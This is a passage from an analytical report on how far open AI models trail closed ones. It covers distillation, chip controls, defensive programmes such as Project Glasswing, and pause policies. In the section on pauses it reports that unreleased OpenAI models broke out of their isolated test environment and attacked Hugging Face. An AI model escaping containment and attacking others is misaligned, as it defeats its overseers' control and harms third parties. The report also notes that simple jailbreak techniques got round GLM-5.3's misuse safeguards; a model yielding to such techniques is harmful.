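| October 2025 | Open and closed models, general ability, 2023–2025 (Epoch AI) | 3 months |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models, five fields (CAISI) | 8 months |
| May 2026 | Open and closed models, general ability, January–May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| July 2026 | Open and closed models, hacking (AISI) | 4–7 months |
| September 2026 | Open and closed models, assembling furniture from photographs (Epoch AI) | About 7 months |
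| October 2026 | Open and closed models, hacking (Epoch AI) | 6–7 months |

The tests differ from row to row, so the last column can't be read as a trend. Only two comparisons hold the method roughly constant. Epoch's general lag rose from three months to four, and the difference in score rose from about 7 points to 8. The later score figure has an uncertainty range of 7 to 11, so the change may be only noise. The earlier figure is also an average over almost three years, while the later one covers only five months.

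AISI found that open models have narrowed the gap with the leading models in hacking. In its internal tests, open models released between January and September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was four months behind on 70 short tasks, where it matched Claude Opus 4.6. AISI also tested a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, on a simulated company network. There, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI trusts the network result less because it rests on few simulated networks.

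AISI warned that its result might not last. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen, and no open model had matched them. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Epoch's October estimate of a six-to-seven-month gap for the newer GLM-5.3 comes from different tests. It is consistent with a gap that narrowed and then widened again, or with one that never changed much.

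Over a longer period, the lag has risen and fallen with no clear trend. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a low of four months and a high of 14. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open models took more than a year to match GPT-4. DeepSeek then released the first really capable open reasoning model only four months after OpenAI's o1-preview, the first reasoning model.

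In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported a projection that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind if new restrictions slow Chinese developers further. The article starts from Mozilla's September estimate of three to six months. It also cites Epoch's six to seven months as a gap in "intelligence", but that figure is for hacking alone.

The article also compares scores on the Artificial Analysis index, where Claude Fable 5.2 has 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro has 47. This 18-point gap is twice the 9-point gap between Claude Fable 5 and GLM-5.2 in June. But Artificial Analysis changed its tests in between, and according to the article, Chinese models did slightly worse on some of the added tests, so some of the apparent widening comes from the new tests.

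### How advances reach followers

The lag is surprisingly short given the difference in resources. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. In the formula Kwa borrowed from Greenblatt, the pace of research rises with computing to the power of 0.45. A developer with a tenth of the computing and equally productive staff would move at 0.1^0.45, or 35 per cent, of the leader's pace and fall almost eight months further behind every year.

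Chinese developers have not fallen behind like that, so on this estimate they get about two-thirds of their progress from other people's work. The exponent is a guess, and the larger Chinese companies have more computing power than MiniMax or Zhipu. But even a much smaller share would make diffusion one of the main influences on the size of the gap.

**Publication and imitation.** Leaders still publish some of their methods, and other developers can learn from a successful product that an approach works, as the Soviet programme did from Hiroshima. Epoch cites AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months despite limited public information. After o1, several laboratories built reasoning models within months, sometimes with several times less computing.

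Even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release would need to train a model with it, which Epoch assumes might take three months. An open model that lags by three or four months may therefore be following nearly as fast as imitation allows. Leaders can easily copy followers too, because DeepSeek and others publish their methods along with their models.

Researchers move in both directions between leading and following developers and take methods with them, though the leaders pay more. Epoch puts early-career salaries at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

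Followers use much of the same open software as leaders and can buy many of the same coding agents, but not the leaders' unreleased models.

A trained model is a file that a thief could copy. At one byte each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A follower that stole a leading closed model would match it at once, but would still lack the methods and staff to build the next one. Distillation already gives followers much of what they would gain from theft, so theft isn't needed to explain their progress.

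In distillation, a developer has a stronger model answer many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This needs little data. Epoch cites a case that used about 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from DeepSeek's R1 model, and says MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude.

Training on another model's output transfers some skills better than others. When developers trained smaller Qwen models on R1's output, a version with 32 billion parameters scored 94 per cent on a mathematics benchmark, against R1's 97. On a set of hard science questions it scored 62 per cent, against R1's 72. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 84 per cent in mathematics but only 34 per cent in science.

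Epoch estimates, without much confidence, that distillation lets a company reach similar ability with several times less computing. That would close only part of a tenfold gap. Distillation also cannot take a follower past the model it learns from, and reasoning in new situations still seems to require a lot of training by trial and error.

### What changed in 2026

By April, Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. In October it described stronger defences against the practice. Developers have also been hiding their models' reasoning steps, which are more useful for training than the answers alone. Tom's Hardware, citing The Information, says DeepSeek is now struggling with these restrictions. Several Chinese laboratories deny that their progress depended on distillation.

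Holding back models has the same effect. If a leader waits two extra months before releasing a model, followers start collecting its answers two months later and release their own version two months later too.

Kimi K3's poor results at hacking may be an early sign of this, and The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible reason. American companies' public models refuse many requests for help with serious attacks, so a developer that relied on their answers could have little to copy in that area, and its own model could do worse there than on ordinary programming.

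Suppose a follower's own research runs at 35 per cent of the leader's pace and diffusion keeps its lag steady at six months. Diffusion must then close the gap at a rate of about 1.3 a year, which would remove nearly three-quarters of it in a year if nothing else changed. The table shows what would happen if a restriction on copying halved that rate, or if the follower's computing were halved relative to the leader's.

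| Change | Lag after one year | Lag in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 6 months |
| Follower's relative computing halves | 6.6 months | 6.9 months |
| Diffusion is half as fast | 8.9 months | 12 months |
| Both | 9.7 months | 13.8 months |

In this example, slower copying can produce a gap of about nine months within a year even if AI contributes nothing to research. Losing computing power has a smaller effect, although it would matter more if experiments were the bottleneck, as Whitfill and Wu think possible. The figures are illustrative, but slower copying and lost computing power are the first two causes to check when a gap widens, and both are outside the feedback loop between AI and research.

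### Chips and rented computing

The United States restricts exports of its most advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies have partly got round this by renting computing in data centres elsewhere in Asia. In 2026 the US Department of Commerce tightened its rules on such rentals. Tom's Hardware relays a Reuters report that Zhipu has postponed releases because it has less access to advanced chips, and a Bloomberg report that data centres in the region now have spare capacity. The spare capacity is good evidence that the rules are having an effect, since the owners would otherwise be earning rent from it.

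DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's chips, but Chinese chips are not yet a full replacement for Nvidia's. Huawei's Ascend 950DT can do about 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second, while Nvidia's new Rubin chip can do 35 to 50 quadrillion. The gap in memory speed, which often limits large models, is smaller, at about fivefold.

American companies are building data centres on a scale that Epoch compares favourably with the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme at their peaks. If most new AI computing goes to them, the American lead will grow for that reason alone. In April, Epoch thought the overall gap in computing had changed little since 2023, and that this was why the gap in ability had changed little too. The gap in computing used for training had grown, though not dramatically, and Epoch had too little data on companies' total computing to be sure. It expected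 no narrowing over the next two or three years. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief executive, has said the gap may be widening.

The latest lag, which Epoch measured in October at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, mostly reflects conditions before the new rental rules, because a company that loses access to chips in September still releases the models it trained over the summer. Any effect of the rules should appear in models released in 2027.

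### What compounding would look like in the data

Epoch considers automated research an unpredictable factor that could widen the gap even if the difference in computing power stayed fixed. In April 2026 it thought the gains from automated research were perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and that this would probably change within a few years.

The gap in months is a poor test for compounding, because a follower on the same path as the leader stays the same number of months behind even as the gap in score grows.

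| Cause | Gap in score | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Each laboratory speeds up on reaching the same level | Grows | Stays the same |
| All laboratories speed up on the same day | Stays the same | Shrinks |
| The leader gets more chips | Grows | Grows |
| Followers find it harder to copy | Grows | Grows |

The autumn reports describe a growing gap, measured in months. This growth is more consistent with an explanation based on chips and copying than with one based on compounding, but compounding may still contribute. A leader with better AI earns more money and can buy more chips, so the lead could be causing some of the difference in computing.

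The best test of whether automated research widens a lead is to compare Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which all have very large amounts of computing and face no export controls. If one of them kept gaining points on the others from one release to the next, without a matching rise in its share of chips, automated research would be a much more likely cause. The gain should also be largest in tasks that a computer can check, such as programming, where AI already helps researchers most. The scores up to spring 2026 show no such pattern. The three companies repeatedly replaced one another in first place, and Meta joined them from far behind.

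Public scores may not show a compounding lead, since it would appear first in models that a company has not released. METR has measured the acceleration inside one laboratory. The same measurement at OpenAI and Google, with dated scores for unreleased models, would show whether the three laboratories are speeding up together.

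## Cases of using a lead to build defences

The best open models trail the leading closed ones by roughly four to eight months. A leader that wants to protect people before its capabilities spread has about that long to do it. Building a defence means finding a weakness, making a remedy, and deploying it wherever the weakness exists. AI already speeds up the first two steps a great deal, but it speeds up deployment much less, because deployment often waits for volunteers, factories, customers or legislatures.

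Suppose, with invented figures, that finding a set of software flaws takes six months, repairing them takes three and installing the repairs everywhere takes twelve, for a total of 21 months. AI that makes finding and repairing ten times as fast cuts the total to 12.9 months. If the leader is six months ahead and installation runs at a steady pace, about 42 per cent of the repairs will be in place when the follower catches up. Without AI, the leader would only just have finished looking for flaws. If installation took one month instead of twelve, the total with AI would be 1.9 months, well within the six-month lead.

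Helen Toner, who co-wrote *When AI Builds AI*, popularised the name "adaptation buffer" for this interval in a 2025 essay. It runs from when a leading developer first reaches a dangerous capability until that capability is widely available. She argued that governments should use the buffer to prepare, because trying to stop the capability from ever spreading would probably fail and would need very intrusive controls.

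### Early access to Claude Mythos

The clearest trial of the idea so far began in early April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company described it as the first model able to turn software flaws into complete working attacks by itself. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, rather than putting the model on general sale. They included a group of launch partners and over 40 others that build or maintain important software.

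Those partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Several told the company they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 and considered 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model.

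In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, health care and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect over 100 million people. It also says that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. About 200 had access in June, at most 0.2 per cent of that number.

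### Finding flaws faster than people can repair them

Anthropic also used its models to search for vulnerabilities in open-source software. Companies build this software into their own products, and volunteers maintain much of it. Anthropic publishes running totals on a dashboard. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied the May totals to a security mailing list, so they can be compared with the totals that Anthropic (2026) gave in November.

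| Open-source flaws, all levels of severity | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by AI | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Repaired by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws repaired | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates, maintainers received about 150 reports a week and repaired about 23 flaws a week. The number of reported but unrepaired flaws tripled to almost 4,500. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear them even if no more reports arrived.

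That projection is too pessimistic in some ways. Not every report needs a repair, because some describe flaws that the maintainers don't think worth fixing, and Anthropic sends others without checking them. The company may also miss repairs that maintainers don't announce. In the other direction, the May total probably includes duplicates. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company removed many duplicates in November, which lowered the number of reports below October's total.

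Human checking causes much of the delay before a report goes out. By November, six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the possible flaws, about 17 per cent, and found 94 per cent of them to be real. The check is still needed because the firms also judge how serious each flaw is, and AI is worse at that. In May, reviewers agreed with only 62 per cent of Mythos Preview's high or critical ratings. Maintainers already receive many poor AI-written reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

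Anthropic wrote in May that a serious flaw takes two weeks on average to repair. That average presumably covers only flaws already repaired, which leaves out the slowest. By then, maintainers had repaired 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported.

Companies that control their own code move much faster. Customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic product that runs on publicly available models, repaired more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Mozilla could put its 271 repairs straight into the next version of Firefox. A repair to an open-source library goes through more steps before it reaches users. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library in billions of devices, that could have let an attacker impersonate a bank's website. The library's maintainers have repaired the flaw, but each device stays exposed until its manufacturer issues an update and the owner installs it. Anthropic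 counts repairs whether or not they have been installed.

The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched, and that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it would not release. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic's dashboard partly addresses the complaint about trust. For each open-source flaw, the company publishes a code computed from the full description, then publishes the description once maintainers have had time to act, so that anyone can confirm that the two match. But outsiders have no such check on the 10,000 flaws that partners found in their own software, which make up most of the programme's claimed benefit.

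### When open models caught up

In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American policy think tank, estimated in late summer that Chinese organisations would be able to deploy one widely by the end of 2026, about four months later.

Both estimates were probably too long. On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, announced that comparable models "have now arrived". Their subject was Zhipu's GLM-5.3, an open model that CAISI had already assessed on 17 September. The head start had lasted a little over five months. In the paper's simulated tests, simple techniques got round GLM-5.3's protections against misuse 64 to 100 per cent of the time.

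Anthropic has a commercial interest in describing a cheap rival as dangerous, and other evidence suggests a slightly longer head start. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI, estimates that GLM-5.3 is level with closed models that probably came a little before Mythos Preview. Open-weight models still improved quickly over the summer. In July, UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 known browser flaws, and it never reached the most serious level of control over the program. The strongest closed models reached that level on about 20.

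When Anthropic updated its totals five weeks after the announcement, maintainers had repaired only one-eighth of the open-source flaws it had reported. Attackers do not necessarily know about all the others. Somebody using GLM-5.3 would have to find them independently, and nobody knows how often that happens. GLM-5.3 also gives a capable tool to defenders who never got into Glasswing.

### OpenAI's restrictions on Astra

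OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it placed in its "Critical" category for hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describe the plan. Most customers would get a version that refuses advanced security work. A small group of testers would get the full abilities first, followed by members of Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders.

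Daybreak has two tiers. According to ITPro's *OpenAI has paused work on its Astra AI model*, the Blue tier gives a wider group of organisations general models for tasks such as responding to attacks and analysing malicious software. The Red tier gives access to specialised models that look for flaws. OpenAI offers $1 billion in subsidised access over six months to local governments, operators of essential services, community banks, charities and open-source maintainers, according to its *Daybreak* page.

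OpenAI pays more attention than Anthropic to repairs. Working with the security company Trail of Bits, it uses its models to look for flaws and to write and test repairs, which experts check before a maintainer sees them. By the start of November this had produced 1,885 findings in 65 open-source projects and 661 repairs, of which maintainers had accepted 458. The accepted repairs equal about 24 per cent of the findings, twice Anthropic's share, and average seven per project, compared with fewer than one in Anthropic's programme.

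The comparison favours OpenAI partly because OpenAI chose a small number of projects and worked closely with them. It would have trouble doing the same for the 680 that received reports from Anthropic. Still, the result supports OpenAI's view that "vulnerability reports, on their own, do not protect anyone". The totals also combine the work of several models, so they don't show what was repaired with Astra's restricted functions. By Barry's estimate, no open model was close to Astra in October.

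Restricting a model slows defenders as well as attackers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many security workers had been getting frequent refusals from leading models, and OpenAI responded in August with a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that refuses less. Astra is stricter than earlier models. When testers tried to trick it into giving forbidden help, it refused 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns that its safety checks will sometimes interrupt legitimate defensive work. A leader therefore has to choose between giving the model to a few trusted defenders, who cannot cover much of the world's software, and giving it to many, some of whom may leak or misuse it.

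### Encryption takes a decade to replace

Changing the encryption that protects most internet traffic takes far longer than repairing a browser. The common methods rely on arithmetic problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve them. Nobody has built one that large, but the weakness has been public for over thirty years.

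The remedy took much longer. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets federal encryption standards, asked for replacement methods in 2016 and published the first finished standards in August 2024. In 2022 the White House had set a goal of removing as much of the risk as feasible by 2035. In November 2024 the institute proposed discouraging common versions of the old methods after 2030 and forbidding the old methods altogether after 2035.

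Waiting for a quantum computer before acting would be too late, because an attacker can record messages now and read them once the machine exists. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the problem as an inequality. If *x* is the number of years the information must stay secret, *y* the number of years needed to replace the encryption and *z* the number of years until a capable quantum computer exists, then some secrets will be exposed if

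*x* + *y* > *z*

Suppose hospital records must stay secret for ten years, replacing the old encryption takes eight, and the computer arrives in fifteen. The first two periods add up to 18 years, so the hospital will finish too late. Records sent with the old encryption between the fifth and eighth years will still need protection when the computer arrives.

An AI leader could reduce *y* by having its systems find the old encryption in millions of programs and rewrite the code. But someone would still have to replace older bank cards, industrial controllers and other equipment that cannot take an update, and both ends of a connection have to support the new method before either can use it. Eight months is about 6 per cent of the time between the first standards and 2035. AI might also reduce *z*, by helping to design quantum computers or by finding better ways to attack the old methods on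 ordinary ones. Keeping such a discovery secret for eight months would help only the organisations that were already close to finishing the switch.

### Screening orders for DNA

Laboratories can send a DNA sequence to a commercial supplier, which makes the DNA to order. To make misuse harder, the supplier can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous viruses and toxins and check that the customer is a genuine researcher. The risk of misuse is well known, and a number of large suppliers already screen orders voluntarily.

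Deployment is the difficult part, because even if 19 of 20 suppliers screen perfectly, a buyer can order from the twentieth. Better AI could recognise dangerous sequences that a simple comparison misses, but only if suppliers use it. IFP wants Congress to pass a law requiring DNA suppliers to screen both customers and orders, though buyers could still turn to suppliers in countries without such a law.

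IFP argues that biology generally favours the attacker. Attacks depend mostly on information and practical know-how, which AI is increasingly good at supplying, while defences depend on physical things such as factories, vaccines and building ventilation. If so, an advance in AI that both sides can use helps the attacker more. A head start is still useful, but less so than for software.

The size of the threat is uncertain. IFP notes that by mid-2025 researchers had not measured a significant benefit to novices from AI, though models have since improved on every biology benchmark. It recommends acting anyway, because defences will take time to build. This seems sensible for screening, which is cheap compared with an outbreak, but less so for measures that cost much more.

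### The case against relying on a buffer

The best argument for using the buffer to prepare is that the cost of reaching a given capability falls quickly. IFP cites an estimate that the computing needed to train a model to a given level may be falling at least tenfold a year. At a tenfold rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $10 million in a year and $1 million in two. A restriction that keeps such a capability away from small groups would have to become much stricter every year, whereas preparing for the capability would need to succeed only once.

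However, preparation may take far longer than the buffer allows. AI had found flaws in open-source software and could write repairs, yet most of the reported flaws were still unfixed after five months. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that a shorter lag leaves defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack. If automated research speeds up the whole field, the buffer will shrink further.

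New models also arrive before defenders have repaired all the flaws that the previous ones could find. IFP estimates that AI's hacking ability doubles about every five months. With an eight-month lead, the leader's models would be about three times as capable at hacking as the follower's (2^(8/5) is 3.0). The leader's next generation could then find more flaws, including some in programs that defenders had already repaired.

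Supporters have a reasonable answer to this for software. A program has a finite number of flaws, and new models can check new code before anyone publishes it. Anthropic hopes this will give defenders a permanent advantage. If it does, each round should leave less to repair. The dashboard can't yet show whether this is happening, because the company was still adding new projects to its search.

The objection is much harder to answer when nobody knows what to prepare for. Anthropic could start Glasswing because its own tests had shown what Mythos Preview could do. If an unreleased model had a dangerous ability that nobody had thought to test for, the buffer would start running out without anyone noticing. The buffer would also be useless if someone stole the model. IFP thinks well-resourced states could already steal a leading company's models, and that the companies cannot currently prevent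 it.

### What uses up the time

A leader also needs time to make its own systems safe. In July 2026 unreleased OpenAI models broke out of their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks to improve isolation and monitoring. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, and on 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experiments.

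Two weeks is about 8 per cent of a six-month lead over open models, but more than a quarter of the roughly seven weeks that the median model stays in first place among the top American companies. OpenAI spent the time on necessary work to protect the world from its own models, but hospitals and software maintainers gained little from it except some delay in Astra's arrival.

A leader can sometimes pause for longer than the length of its lead before the follower catches up. The follower in the earlier example is six months behind and gets about two-thirds of its progress from copying. If the leader stops, the follower at first closes the gap at one month per month, then slows down as it has less left to copy. By this calculation, it takes almost ten months to catch up.

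Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for slowing development at the frontier to gain an extra year or two. No company could gain that much time alone without losing its lead, even in this favourable example, so rivals would have to slow down too.

Anthropic has tied its pauses to the size of its lead. In February 2026, it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a promise to stop development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The reasoning is that a pause by one company achieves little if a less careful rival takes its place. But if every company reasons this way and leads are only a few weeks long, none will pause. The policy also gives a company that wants to be careful a reason to race, since it needs a significant lead before it would pause.

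More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July asking the US government to support international work on ways to "pace" automated AI research. IFP thought the term too vague and proposed a definition. Experts would set thresholds beyond which automated research is likely to cause serious harm. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move staff and chips to making AI safer, strengthening society's defences or finding new uses for existing models. Progress could still be much faster than today's, and much of the time gained would go into defence.

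Countries that make an agreement need a way to check that the other side is complying. IFP suggests fitting data centres with meters that record data such as power use, to show what kind of work the chips are doing without revealing its content. A government could also rerun a small sample of the work to check that it gets the declared results. These methods are not ready, and by an optimistic count barely 50 people in the world work on them. IFP expects that without them, any reliable agreement would require large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres.

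### Rivals may not wait

A country that believes its rival is about to gain a permanent lead may try to stop it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, explains why. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that a runaway AI project threatens its rivals because the leader could dominate everyone else if it keeps control of the system, and would endanger everyone if it loses control. They conclude that rivals have good reason to sabotage the project, starting with covert interference and going as far as physical attacks on data centres if necessary.

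*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace, because no country would try to pull far ahead in AI if it expected rivals to sabotage its projects. The paper calls this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to use a compounding lead for defence. The more AI research speeds itself up, the sooner rivals have reason to interfere, and a leader that promised to use its advantage only for protection could not easily prove that it would.

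The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak in one respect, because aircraft can detect traces of a nuclear test but not of a research speed-up. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, could only roughly estimate the company's speed-up, and a foreign intelligence agency would usually know less. Its government might therefore miss a real breakaway or attack because of a false alarm.

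Sabotage may also achieve too little to be worth the risk. Large American companies train models in many places and can keep copies of their best ones, so damage to one site might delay them by only a few months. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang could reply that a few months is enough when the lead is only eight months. But an open attack on American soil could start a war, and a rival would have to weigh that risk against a threat it could not see clearly.

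The kind of defence a leader builds should affect how threatened its rivals feel. Repairs to open-source software protect Chinese companies as much as American ones, and anyone can read them. A leader that spends its time on such repairs gives rivals less reason to interfere than one that keeps its defences for itself. But a model that finds flaws to repair can also find flaws to attack, and rivals who read the published repairs still cannot tell whether the leader is keeping other flaws secret.

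### The Institute for Progress proposals

IFP's report makes 23 recommendations to US policymakers on automated AI research. They are meant to be worth adopting even if automated research matters less than people fear. Repairing software and watching for outbreaks both meet that standard. The table lists the main proposals for strengthening society's defences, which the report calls resilience.

| Proposal | What it would do | Time, money or law it needs |
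|---|---|---|
| Operation Patchlight | Give AI tools and free computing to defenders, to find and repair flaws in open-source code | Three years |
| The Great Refactor | Have AI translate hundreds of millions of lines of old code into Rust, a programming language that prevents many common flaws | Until 2030 |
| Shared threat monitoring | Let internet, cloud and financial companies pool data to spot AI-run attacks | Systems that do not exist yet |
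| Screening of DNA orders | Require suppliers to check orders and customers | An act of Congress |
| Early warning of outbreaks | Sequence genetic material from travellers, waste water and clinics | $80 million a year |
| Stockpiles and standby factories | Have respirators, drugs and vaccine production ready before a pandemic | Permanent funding |

The Great Refactor would remove whole classes of flaw, so it would hold up better against later models than fixing flaws one by one. It would also be harder to deploy, because every program that relies on the old code would have to work with the new version. AI translates code well when tests can confirm that the new program behaves like the old one, but many old programs have few tests.

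IFP also wants to lengthen the lead itself. It estimates that America is about eight months ahead of China, and attributes this to America having roughly ten times as much computing power for AI. It proposes tighter export controls on chips and chipmaking machines, which it estimates could raise the computing advantage to well over a hundredfold and add several months to the lead. Stopping Chinese companies from distilling American models could add another seven months, according to an American industry estimate. IFP says the lead might exceed two years in the best case.

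Eight months plus seven is fifteen, so the chip controls would have to add at least nine more to reach two years. That is a lot for "several months", although IFP may be counting other measures too. The companies behind the seven-month estimate would benefit from the restrictions it supports. China might respond to the controls by investing more in its own chips. The controls also make cooperation harder, although IFP recommends talks with Beijing on managing the risks of automated research. IFP expects a longer lead to strengthen the American position in those talks, but if China fears being left behind, it could see the controls as part of a bid for dominance.

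Even a two-year lead would end before Operation Patchlight finished its three-year programme or the translation work reached its 2030 deadline. But neither project has to finish to be useful. A few thousand libraries appear in a very large number of products, so defenders who began with the most widely used code could protect many people in the first year.
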